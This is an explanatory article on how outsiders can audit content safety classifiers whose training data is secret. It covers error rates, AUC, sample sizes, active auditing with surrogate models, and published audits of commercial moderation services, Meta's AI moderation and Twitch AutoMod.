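# Auditing a Content Safety Classifier When Its Training Data Is Secret

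## What is a content safety classifier, and what is kept secret about it?

A content safety classifier, also called a moderation model, scores text or images for categories of harm, such as harassment or graphic violence, so that a website or app can block an item, flag it or let it through. Social networks run these classifiers on posts and comments, and chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. To build one, a developer collects examples, has people or other models label them as violating or acceptable, and trains a model to reproduce the labels. Developers almost never publish those examples. A researcher, regulator or user who wants to know what the classifier permits in practice therefore has to audit it, which means testing it systematically from outside, without access to the training examples.

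Automated moderation is older than these models. The EFF, a digital rights group, traces it to spam filters, keyword blacklists and software that matches files against known illegal images. In 2017 Facebook called its use of AI against extremist posts "fairly recent". A year later Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99 percent before any human saw it. That figure covers only removed content and doesn't measure how many extremist posts stayed up or how many innocent ones were taken down.

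### One comment, from text to action

Suppose someone writes on a hobby forum that chess players are vermin and the town should be rid of them. The forum's software sends the text to a classifier, in this case OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service that developers call over the internet. The endpoint covers thirteen categories: harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence, plus seven narrower ones such as threatening harassment and instructions for self-harm. For each category, it returns a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag. A higher score means the model is more confident that the category applies, not that the content is worse.

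Suppose the comment scores 0.74 for harassment and 0.22 for hate (both numbers are invented). A higher score for harassment would fit OpenAI's descriptions. OpenAI defines hate as content that targets people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability, and it uses chess players as its example of a group whose abuse counts as harassment instead.

The forum's owner has set thresholds that determine what happens to a comment at each score. Above 0.8 the software removes the comment, between 0.5 and 0.8 it holds it for a human moderator, and below 0.5 it publishes it. This comment is held for a moderator. A stricter forum with the same classifier and a single cut-off at 0.7 would delete the comment at the same score and send the writer a warning. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. Its documentation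 gives no cut-offs for its own true-or-false flags.

### Fixed categories and written policies

With a fixed-list classifier like OpenAI's, the developer decides during training what counts as harassment. A deployer can adjust a threshold or ignore a category, but cannot change what a category covers. The same is true of Perspective API, which scores short texts for "toxicity" and for attributes such as threat and insult. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 and will close it at the end of 2026. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the tool, reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

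A guard model is a classifier, built from a language model, that checks the messages going into or coming out of a chatbot. Many guard models take the rules as part of the input. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's early version. Each request contains numbered categories with plain descriptions of what each allows and forbids, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The model labels the question safe and the reply unsafe, and adds the code for criminal planning. A developer can also use the probability the model assigned to the first word of its answer, "safe" or "unsafe", as a score.

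To get the model to apply the written policy it was given, rather than the rules it absorbed in training, Inan and colleagues altered some training examples. They deleted the category that a harmful text violated from the policy and changed the text's label to "safe", which was correct under the edited policy.

Google's ShieldGemma also takes a written policy. So do the two models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which reason step by step from whatever policy the developer supplies. The developer can read that reasoning, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) notes. Part of a guard model's policy can still be secret from someone who has the prompt, because a rule like "do not encourage violence" leaves many cases open, and the model's training determines how it decides them. A deployer may also keep the prompt private.

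### Stated policy and effective policy

The stated policy is the set of rules an operator publishes. The effective policy is what the classifier actually flags at the threshold in use. The annotation guidelines, which are the instructions given to whoever labelled the training examples, come between the two, and a rule can change at each step.

The gap between stated and effective policy is well documented for Perspective API. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that the labelling scheme joined these two conditions with "or", so annotators could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone. The model was therefore trained on labels that did not match the public definition. They also report that the system scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a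 limit the published documentation omitted. An insult at character 600 would violate the stated policy but have no effect on the score.

### What outsiders lack, and why

An auditor usually lacks the training examples, the full annotation guidelines, information on who the annotators were, the version history and the thresholds deployers chose. Perspective API was more open than most commercial services, but Hartmann and colleagues write that Jigsaw did not document the annotators' demographics or the data sources, and retrained the model without a changelog. Annotators matter because the model is trained to reproduce their judgments. The EFF cites a 2025 Center for Democracy and Technology report that found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired few annotators who speak those languages.

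There are decent reasons for some of this secrecy. Training examples are things people wrote, perhaps in private or about a named victim, and publishing them would repeat the harm. Some of the material is illegal to hold, which is also why OpenAI tells developers never to send known child sexual abuse images to its moderation endpoint. Labels cost money, and if they were published, a competitor could train on them for free. Publication could also help people evade the classifier. Meta (2026), announcing a new enforcement system, named drug sales and scams as areas where adversaries constantly change tactics. If Meta published the code words its models recognise, dealers would know which words to drop.

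These reasons explain only part of the secrecy, though. Privacy and criminal law are reasons to withhold the examples themselves, but not a changelog or a count of annotators by language. The worry about gaming is a strong reason to withhold thresholds and current slang, but a weak one to withhold error rates. Inan and colleagues published their category guidelines and the number of examples in each category (89 prompts about suicide and self-harm, 3,915 about criminal planning), so a company can evidently disclose that much while keeping the examples to itself. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* says platforms have frequently refused to give details of their automation, or have made misleading statements about it.

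What an auditor can learn without these things depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer), but not the training data. OpenAI's endpoint allows only black-box access, while anyone can download Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard and inspect them.

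Black boxes also differ in how much information they return. If the service gives scores, an auditor can tell a comment that passed at 0.49 from one that passed at 0.03, and can see how the score changes with the wording. If it gives only verdicts, both comments are "allowed", and the auditor can find the boundary only by rewording a text until the verdict changes. Facebook and Instagram users typically get even less information. When a post disappears, they may not know whether a classifier or a person removed it.

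### Counting errors

In a hypothetical test, an auditor gathers 200 comments, 50 that violate the rules and 150 that do not, and records the classifier's score for each one.

| Score | Violating comments | Acceptable comments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 24 | 3 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 16 | 12 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 6 | 45 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 4 | 90 |
| Total | 50 | 150 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags 15 of the 150 acceptable comments, so its false positive rate, the share of acceptable items flagged, is 10%. It passes 10 of the 50 violating comments, so its false negative rate, the share of violating items passed, is 20%. Auditors call false positives over-moderation and false negatives under-moderation. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers the false positive rate to 2% but raises the false negative rate to 52%. Because error rates depend on the threshold, an auditor who does not know the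 threshold in use cannot tell which pair of rates applies to users.

AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a random violating item scores higher than a random acceptable one, so it does not depend on a threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table's 50 violating and 150 acceptable comments form 50 × 150 = 7,500 pairs. Each of the 24 violating comments in the top row scores higher than the 147 acceptable comments in lower rows and ties with 3. Counting a tie as half, that row contributes 24 × 148.5 = 3,564. The other rows contribute 2,256, 675 and 180. The total is 6,675, and dividing by 7,500 gives an AUC of 0.89. AUC measures how well the classifier ranks comments, so it does not show how many people lost a comment they should have kept.

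Companies often publish a different figure, precision, which is the share of flagged items that violate the rules. At the 0.5 threshold, precision is 40 out of 55, or 73%. Precision depends heavily on how common violations are. If the same classifier, with the same two error rates, is run on 10,000 comments of which only 100 violate the rules, it will correctly flag 80 of them and wrongly flag 990 acceptable comments, so precision drops to about 7%.

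All of these numbers also depend on the comments being sorted correctly into the two columns. In a real audit, a person or a model sorts them according to its own interpretation of the rules.

### Meta's move to AI moderation

The missing information matters in 2026 because Meta is handing over to AI much of the work that human reviewers did on Facebook and Instagram. In March the company said it would deploy more advanced systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, language models have already replaced about half of human review requests, and Meta plans to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The models learned from human reviewers' past decisions, which outsiders cannot inspect.

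Meta told the Guardian that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 percent more actual violations (statement reproduced in Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Employees quoted in the Guardian's 25 November report described "a mess" in which the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, posts come down when they should stay up, and users find it harder than before to get a mistake fixed.

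Users have complained too. In *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) relays a New York Times investigation that included a couple who lost an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. More than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking for explanations and human review of appeals. Meta's spokesman answered that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times raised. This may well be true, but nobody outside Meta can check it without a version history.

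Both accounts could be right. Suppose human reviewers made 1,000 mistakes on English posts and 100 on Arabic ones, and the new system makes 800 and 157. Total mistakes have fallen by 13%, from 1,100 to 957, but mistakes on Arabic posts have risen by 57%. These numbers are invented, but Meta's results also vary by area. In March it reported a fall of more than 60% in mistakes on adult sexual solicitation. If that test and the later average measured the same thing, some other areas must have improved by less than 13%, or got worse.

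To settle this, an outsider would need to know what Meta counted as a mistake, on which posts, in which languages, and who decided the right answer. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares its models with its most experienced reviewers and requires the models to meet "specific accuracy benchmarks", but it does not state those benchmarks. The employees' testimony is also limited, because people who see wrongful removals every day still cannot infer an error rate from them.

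Meta's regular statistics do not fill the gap. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was wrong. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company's own labellers judge samples of removed content, and that the figure covers automated systems and human reviewers together. It therefore cannot show whether the AI does better than the people it replaces, or measure the violations both missed. Meta also publishes estimates of how common violating content remains, but its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to changes in how Meta trained reviewers and ran their reviews, which had altered the labels.

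The same document gives a much more favorable figure, that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in one quarter. This is compatible with a precision of 91%, because the 0.1% is a share of hundreds of billions of items, nearly all of which nobody would think of removing. Even so, 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. Figures cited by Meta's critics can also be unclear about the denominator. The EFF cites leaked company documents for the claim that algorithms meant to detect terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". If that were a false positive rate, about three quarters of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have been deleted, which is hard to believe. More probably, 77% of the deletions were mistakes, which would be a very poor precision of 23%.

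The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, has seen more than other outside bodies. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) mentions "early, confidential access" to the deployment of the new system. Days after the March announcement, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, had urged Meta in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* to publish the results of its testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), so that people could see how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. In October the Board was inviting public comments on how to test and audit such systems.

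## How much can queries alone reveal?

In one favorable case, a few queries reveal a rule almost completely. Suppose a forum runs every comment through OpenAI's moderation endpoint and deletes those that score above a secret cut-off for harassment. An auditor can score comments on the same endpoint, post them, and watch which ones disappear. If a comment that scores 0.5 stays up and one that scores 0.75 disappears, the cut-off lies between those scores. Each further comment, chosen to score in the middle of the remaining range, halves that range. After seven posts in total, the range is 1/2⁷, or about 0.008, wide. If the cut-off is 0.7, the auditor then knows that it lies between 0.695 and 0.703.

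This procedure, called binary search, works because scores have an order. Once the comment at 0.75 disappears, the auditor knows that any comment with a higher score would too. Without that shortcut, the auditor would have to post about a hundred comments, with scores spaced 0.01 apart, to get similar precision.

### Text has no scale

Someone auditing the classifier itself has no such order to work with. If the classifier flags "chess players are vermin", the auditor still doesn't know whether it flags "my brother says chess players are vermin and I've told him to stop", or a version that spells "vermin" with a 3. The classifier's scores put all texts in order, but the auditor can find out where a text falls only by sending it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words, and although nearly all of them are nonsense, there are still far too many sensible ones to send.

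The auditor has to choose which texts to test, and the findings apply to texts like those. That choice can greatly affect the results. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested publicly available detection models on 240,000 tweets, sampled at random from everything posted on Twitter on 21 September 2022 and labelled for hate speech. The models did much worse on these tweets than on standard academic datasets, especially in non-European languages. One reason was that the groups attacked in the academic datasets were not the ones mostly attacked on Twitter.

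### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 threats at random from a large archive, and the classifier flags every one. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If the classifier misses a share *p* of such threats, the chance of no misses in 3,000 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or just under 0.1%. A higher miss rate would very probably have produced at least one miss, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the rate. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for adverse events in small medical trials. The rule of three, a common shortcut, puts the upper bound at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without an error, so 30 such trials can't rule out an error rate of nearly 10%.

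The bound applies only to texts drawn the same way. It doesn't cover threats in another language, or threats from a forum whose users have their own slang. The formula also assumes independent draws. If the auditor makes 3,000 threats by putting 300 names into each of ten sentences, they are probably worth closer to ten observations than 3,000.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare blind spots. If a classifier misses threats phrased as weather forecasts, and one threat in 10,000 takes this form, a random sample of 3,000 threats has only a 26% chance of including at least one. An auditor who suspects the blind spot can write ten such threats in a few minutes and see the classifier miss them all, although those ten won't show how often real users write that way. One confirmed miss proves that a classifier can fail. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Under manipulations,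 are some AI models harder to audit?* that an auditor would have to send every possible input to prove that it never does.

### Comparing two groups

Comparisons between groups need more texts than many people expect. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 15% of acceptable comments about one religion and 10% of acceptable comments about another. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for how many comments an auditor needs to detect such a difference. With groups of equal size, the number of acceptable comments per group is

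*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, which means about one audit in twenty would find a difference even if the two rates were equal. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, which means four audits in five will detect the difference if the rates are 15% and 10%. The second bracket measures how much the results vary from sample to sample. The denominator is the square of the gap, so smaller gaps require much larger samples. To tell 12.5% from 10%, the auditor needs about 2,500 acceptable comments per group.

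These counts include only acceptable comments, which the auditor has to find first. If a quarter of the collection violates the rules, the auditor has to label about 910 comments to get 680 acceptable ones. Measuring missed violations takes much more labelling. Suppose the auditor wants to compare miss rates of 15% and 10%, and only 1% of comments on the site violate the rules. The auditor would have to label about 68,000 randomly sampled comments per group to find 680 violating ones. An auditor who can't label that many has to use a collection where violations are more common, and its violations may differ from those on the site.

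Singh and colleagues treat such numbers as rough approximations. The auditor has to guess both rates in advance, perhaps from a small pilot study. They write that an auditor who cannot randomly sample the site's real users should state the conclusion for the population actually sampled.

### Version spaces

In both calculations, each answer is evidence about one text, whereas in binary search each answer ruled out a whole range of cut-offs. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) asked whether an auditor could do something similar with an entire model.

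They start with the version space, an idea from a 1982 paper by Tom Mitchell. It is the set of all models, within some class the auditor considers possible, that agree with every answer so far. In the forum example, the version space after two posts contains every cut-off between 0.5 and 0.75. The version space shrinks as more answers come in.

An auditor measuring a gap between two groups can stop once all the models consistent with the classifier's answers have nearly the same gap, even if those models still disagree about thousands of individual texts. To reach that point, the auditor looks for the two remaining models with the largest and smallest gaps, and sends inputs chosen to rule such pairs out. Choosing each query based on earlier answers is called active auditing.

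For simple models, an auditor can need far fewer queries than random sampling takes. With random sampling, the number of queries grows as 1/ε², where ε is the error the auditor will accept, so an error of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 queries. Yan and Zhang also studied linear classifiers, which multiply each input feature by a weight, add the results and compare the total with a cut-off. When each group's features follow a bell curve, their method needs on the order of *d* ln(*d*/ε) queries for *d* features, or about 70 for ten features and the same error. Both figures ignore constant factors. In experiments on records of criminal defendants and school students, with limits of 20 to 120 queries, their general-purpose algorithm left a narrower range of possible gaps than random sampling did at every limit.

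The measured gap, demographic parity, is the difference between the shares of two groups that receive a positive decision. For a content safety classifier, this would be the difference in how often it flags texts about each group. The gap is easy to measure because no one has to judge which texts break the rules, but it mixes errors with real differences. If 20% of comments about one group and 5% of comments about another are abusive, a classifier that makes no errors has a gap of 15 percentage points.

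A bigger problem is that text classifiers are far more flexible than linear ones. Yan and Zhang prove that for any sufficiently flexible class, there is some model and some collection of inputs on which no strategy does much better than random sampling. Godinot and colleagues consider the extreme case of a class containing every possible way of labelling the texts. The auditor then learns nothing about one text from the answer about another, so choosing queries cleverly doesn't help. Suppose the auditor has sent 10% of the texts about each group. One model consistent with the answers flags all the remaining texts about the first group and none about the second, and another does the reverse. The gaps between the groups' flag rates under these two models differ by 1.8, out of a maximum of 2.

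That sounds hopeless, but random sampling still works here. Because the auditor picked the 10% by chance, the gap in a large enough sample is very likely to be close to the gap in the whole collection, for the model that gave the answers. The range of 1.8 matters if the operator could switch to another model after the audit, which is what Godinot and colleagues were worried about. (An operator might also answer auditors differently from everyone else, and then neither method is safe.)

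### BAFA

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) adapts active auditing to language models. Its method, BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), measures the difference between a classifier's AUC on texts about one group and its AUC on texts about another. For example, AUCs of 0.90 and 0.76 give a gap of 0.14. Because computing AUC requires scores, BAFA would not work on a service that returns only verdicts.

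Nobody can list every language model that fits a set of answers. BAFA uses surrogate models instead, which are models the auditor trains to imitate the audited one. In this study they were copies of BERT, a small open language model with 110 million parameters. The procedure has four steps:

1. The auditor assembles a pool of texts, each with a label (violating or acceptable) and a group, and sends the classifier one text for each combination of label and group.
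2. The auditor trains two surrogates. Both have to match the classifier's scores to within 0.01 on every text sent so far. Subject to that, training makes the group gap as large as possible in one surrogate and as small as possible in the other. The two gaps are the ends of an interval, and its midpoint is the current estimate.
3. The auditor runs both surrogates on texts the classifier has not yet seen, and sends it the 16 on which their scores differ most. An adjustment keeps the mix of groups and labels close to that of the pool.
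4. The auditor adds the new scores and goes back to step 2, until the interval is narrow enough.

Suppose one surrogate gives 0.9 to a comment that quotes a racist insult to criticize it, and the other gives it 0.2. If the classifier returns 0.88, training has to change the second surrogate, which will probably raise its scores for similar comments too. One answer can then narrow the interval by much more than that comment alone accounts for.

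Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on two targets. The first was a hate speech classifier that they ran locally and had deliberately biased by flipping training labels for comments about marginalized groups until the AUC gap was about 0.14. They audited it with about 50,000 comments from Civil Comments, a dataset of reader comments on English-language news sites. The second was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which they asked to infer people's occupations from short biographies. They compared how well its scores identified professors among men and among women, and found a gap of about 0.02 to 0.045 that no one had deliberately introduced.

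The table gives the number of queries each method needed to bring its average error over 20 runs below a target. Stratified sampling draws at random while keeping each group's share fixed. The middle column shows results for a version of BAFA that trains the two surrogates but picks its queries by stratified sampling.

| Dataset and target error | Stratified sampling | Surrogates only | BAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
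| Civil Comments, 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| Civil Comments, 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| Biographies, 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| Biographies, 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

The main result is the drop from 5,956 queries to 144, a factor of 41. The 5,956 figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,268 to 7,652, so the true factor could be much smaller. An auditor who only wants to know whether a gap as large as 0.14 exists may not need BAFA. After 250 queries, stratified sampling had an average error of 0.064, which would usually be small enough to detect such a gap.

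Most of the reduction in queries on Civil Comments came from the surrogates. They cut the number from 5,956 to 457, and choosing queries by disagreement then cut it to 144. The surrogates help because they estimate a score for every text in the pool, including the tens of thousands that the auditor never sent to the classifier.

This is probably also how BAFA gets around the theorem of Godinot and colleagues. The theorem allows for models that treat similar comments in completely unrelated ways, which real classifiers mostly don't do, and neither does BERT. If the surrogates generalize from one comment to the next in roughly the same way as the target, their predictions for unsent texts will be good. Otherwise, the interval can be wrong.

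BAFA's interval contained the true gap 95% of the time on Civil Comments, but only 33% of the time in the biography study (37% for a variant with a different rule for choosing queries). Hartmann and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between BERT and GPT-4.1-mini, and advise treating the interval in such cases as a working indicator without any guarantee. They add that the true gap fell outside the interval by only about 0.01 on average, but that could be half of a gap of 0.02. Meeting the looser target of 0.05 means even less here, since an auditor who sent no queries and guessed zero would have met it. BAFA was also less accurate than stratified sampling early on, with an average error of 0.098 after 100 queries, compared with 0.058.

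Hartmann and colleagues could check their intervals because they knew the true gap in both studies. Someone auditing a secret classifier doesn't know the true gap, and can't tell from the interval alone whether the surrogates resemble the target. They could set aside a few hundred random queries as a check, but that would use up much of the saving in queries.

### What BAFA needs

BAFA reduces the number of queries an auditor needs but not the number of labels. Its calculations assume that the auditor already knows, for every text in the pool, whether it breaks the rules and which group it concerns. The pool held about 50,000 texts in each of the two studies. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, so paying people to label the texts would cost far more than querying it. The method makes most sense when a suitable labelled collection already exists and queries are expensive or limited, for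 instance when an auditor wants to repeat a test after every update.

The method also needs computing power. A full run took about four to six hours on a single high-end graphics processor, mostly to retrain the two surrogates in each round. The surrogates must be able to resemble the target. BERT was good enough for English news comments, but an auditor working in Maghrebi Arabic or Kiswahili would first have to find a small model that handles the language well. Even in English, a separate BERT model that the researchers trained only to imitate the hate speech classifier needed 500 to 750 queries to reproduce the classifier's group gap. Using surrogates to describe a classifier's policy is even more demanding.

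Imitation also gives operators a reason to refuse an audit, since a good enough surrogate is a copy of their product. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) try to avoid this by learning only how a model's decisions compare across groups. Their "bias probe" estimates the gap between groups and identifies the kinds of input where it is largest, but many different models could still fit the results. They prove upper and lower limits on the number of queries, which depend on how complex the comparisons between groups can be. This answers a question that Yan and Zhang had left open. The gap is again a difference in how often each group gets a positive decision, so an auditor of a content safety classifier would still need labels to find out how much of the gap is due to mistakes.

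## What do labelled test sets show about deployed services?

The most common kind of audit uses texts that people have already labelled. Researchers have published many such datasets, usually to train or compare hate speech detectors. An auditor sends each text to the service, converts the returned score into a verdict, and counts how often the verdict differs from the label. If the dataset also records which group each text is about, the auditor can calculate false positive and false negative rates for each group.

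Using an existing labelled test set avoids the labelling costs that BAFA does not reduce, but it also means relying on someone else's definition of a violation.

### Five services, four datasets

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial services: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective API, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and the text moderation in Google's Natural Language API, which is separate from Perspective. They sent more than five million queries in three experiments. The first compared error rates on labelled texts, the second swapped the group named in a sentence, and the third looked for the words that caused the errors. The first experiment used about 105,000 texts, so one pass through all five services took about half a million queries. The team ran it in March and April 2024, repeated it in June and July,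 and got consistent results.

The texts came from four English datasets. Civil Comments, the news-site comments that BAFA also used, supplied 50,000. HateXplain supplied 14,000 short posts, in which the hate is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus, or SBIC, supplied 33,000 real posts, and ToxiGen supplied 7,800 sentences, largely written by a language model. Both focus on implicit hate, which demeans a group through stereotypes, sarcasm or insinuation, without slurs or open threats. To avoid disputed cases, Hartmann and colleagues kept only texts on which at least three annotators agreed. Since every service has its own categories, they picked the ones closest to each dataset's labels and used the highest score among them.

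The table shows the share of hateful texts each service missed and the share of acceptable texts it flagged on two of the datasets.

| Service | ToxiGen, missed | ToxiGen, wrongly flagged | HateXplain, missed | HateXplain, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9% | 7.2% | 20.0% | 44.2% |
| Google | 35.5% | 39.1% | 4.0% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI | unclear | unclear | 8.9% | 41.1% |
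| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 20.6% | 42.3% |

Perspective missed three quarters of ToxiGen's hateful sentences and almost never flagged an acceptable one. On HateXplain, Google caught nearly all the hate but also flagged more than three quarters of the acceptable posts. Even the best of the five services wrongly flagged 41% of them. One likely reason is that these models misclassify crude language as hate. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested detection models on real tweets and found that 38% of the tweets with the highest hate scores were offensive but did not target a protected group.

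The table omits OpenAI's ToxiGen figures because the published ones can't be right. The paper reports that the service missed 33.2% of hateful texts and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. When half the texts are hateful, accuracy is 100% minus the average of the two error rates, which gives 80.6%, but the paper reports 70.3%. The other four services' figures pass this check. An earlier report on the project, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, gives 56.0% missed and 33.2% wrongly flagged, which doesn't match the printed accuracy either. If the decimal point is misplaced and the second figure should be 3.3%, accuracy comes out at 70.3% and the F1 score, another summary of both kinds of error, at 68.1%, both as printed. This correction is a guess, but if it is right, OpenAI's endpoint missed more than half of the implicit hate rather than a third.

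The paper describes all four datasets as evenly split between hateful and non-hateful text, but the accuracies it reports for HateXplain only fit if about 59% of the posts were hateful. This smaller discrepancy would not change the error rates in the table, because each is calculated from hateful posts alone or non-hateful posts alone.

### Cut-offs

Perspective was slightly better than Amazon at ranking ToxiGen's hateful sentences above its acceptable ones, with an AUC of 0.83 against 0.79, although its 75.4% looks much worse than Amazon's 51.9%. Most of the hateful sentences scored below Perspective's cut-off. A website that cared about implicit hate could lower the cut-off and catch many more of them, though it would also flag more acceptable sentences.

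Google has a different problem on HateXplain. Its AUC was 0.52, barely above chance, so moving the cut-off would mostly trade one kind of error for the other. An auditor who reports only error rates can't tell the two problems apart.

Customers get little guidance on choosing a cut-off. Hartmann and colleagues found that only Perspective, of the five services, gave real guidance. Google told customers in its documentation not to rely on the scores for accuracy, and disclaimed responsibility for how customers used them. An auditor who picks a cut-off in the middle of the range may therefore be testing a setting that few customers use, or one that nearly all of them use because they have no other guidance.

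### Differences between groups

Hartmann and colleagues compared eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people. Their main measure was pinned AUC. To calculate it for one group, the auditor mixes texts about that group with an equal number drawn at random from the whole dataset and computes AUC on the mixture. The random half gives every group a common point of comparison.

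On Civil Comments, three services had their lowest values for texts about LGBTQIA+ people and their second lowest for texts about Black people. Perspective's were 0.86 and 0.87, compared with 0.94 for texts about women. Some other gaps were much larger. Google flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Only 200 of those sentences were hateful, so Google flagged at least 185 of the 200 acceptable ones.

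Sample size hardly matters for a failure that large, but it does for finer comparisons. The best group result in the audit is Perspective's 0.98 for Latinx people on Civil Comments, which rests on 130 comments, about 65 of them acceptable. If a service wrongly flags 10% of such acceptable comments, a sample of 65 gives an estimate with a margin of about seven percentage points either way. Telling 10% from 15% requires a sample of about 680 per group, according to Singh and colleagues' formula.

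Hartmann and colleagues concluded that the services over-moderate speech about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people and under-moderate hate against disabled, Asian and Latinx people. They also noted a weakness in such comparisons, since one group's texts may include more borderline cases than another's. If acceptable comments about Muslims often discuss terrorist attacks and acceptable comments about women rarely do, a classifier that scores mentions of violence as more harmful will wrongly flag more comments about Muslims, even if the word "Muslim" has no effect on the score. The comments are removed either way, but the developer would have to fix how the classifier handles violence rather than how it handles the word "Muslim".

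### A live product

Anyone can query these five services, which makes them convenient to test. A social network's own system is harder to reach. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited Twitch's AutoMod through the same chat window that users see. Twitch is a live-streaming site with public chat, and AutoMod holds back messages of kinds the streamer doesn't want. The researchers chose Twitch after looking through 43 large platforms, because its moderation used machine learning and not just a list of banned words, and because they could post hateful test messages in streams that only the research team was watching.

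The researchers used three bots. One posted the messages, one read the chat as a viewer would, and one received AutoMod's notices of held messages, each of which included a category such as racism or misogyny. In December 2024 and January 2025, they sent about 300,000 messages. Twitch kept banning the bots, and the team used 30 developer accounts.

Some messages reached neither of the listening bots. Most of these contained particular slurs, and the researchers suspect that a site-wide filter removes them before AutoMod sees them. More than half of the hateful test messages about sexuality and gender identity failed to reach the bots. A test through the live product therefore measures everything between the sender and the reader, which is what matters to users, but the auditor can't always tell which component produced the result.

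*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* reports that Twitch's AutoMod, with the relevant filters at their strictest setting, blocked 22% of the hateful messages and 16% of the acceptable ones. On the two datasets of implicit hate, it blocked only 6% and 7%. About 90% of the hateful messages that got through contained no swear words. The researchers then replaced each group's name with a slur in 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had passed, and it blocked all 110. Twitch's stated policy forbids content that promotes prejudice, including negative stereotypes, but on these test messages AutoMod enforced something much closer to a ban on slurs.

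The streamer can't do much about this by changing the settings. On one implicit hate dataset, going from the mildest active filter level to the strictest raised the share of hate blocked from 5.3% to 6.4%. Perspective's misses on ToxiGen were largely due to the choice of cut-off, but AutoMod seems to lack the information it would need for a different cut-off to help.

### Stories that a filter blocks

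Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) studied only false positives in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*. Because people increasingly use chatbots to help write stories and scripts, the researchers wanted to know whose stories the filters would block. They tested Perspective, Google's and OpenAI's services, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude with a moderation prompt. Their seven datasets contained about 568,000 texts. Four consisted of online comments and similar short texts, and three were meant to resemble what people do with generative AI: a test set from OpenAI, film plots and summaries of television episodes. The study covered nine identity groups, including majorities as well as minorities: men, women, Christians, non-Christians, straight people, LGBT people, white people, non-white people and disabled people.

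For services that return verdicts, the measure is a ratio:

suppression of a group = false positive rate for texts about the group / false positive rate for all texts

A value of 2 means that the service wrongly flags acceptable texts about the group twice as often as acceptable texts in general. For services that return scores, Proebsting and colleagues compared median scores in the same way. Perspective did best, with no group above 1.58. The values for OpenAI's verdicts reached 2.19 for non-Christians on the comments and 5.05 for men on the generative AI texts.

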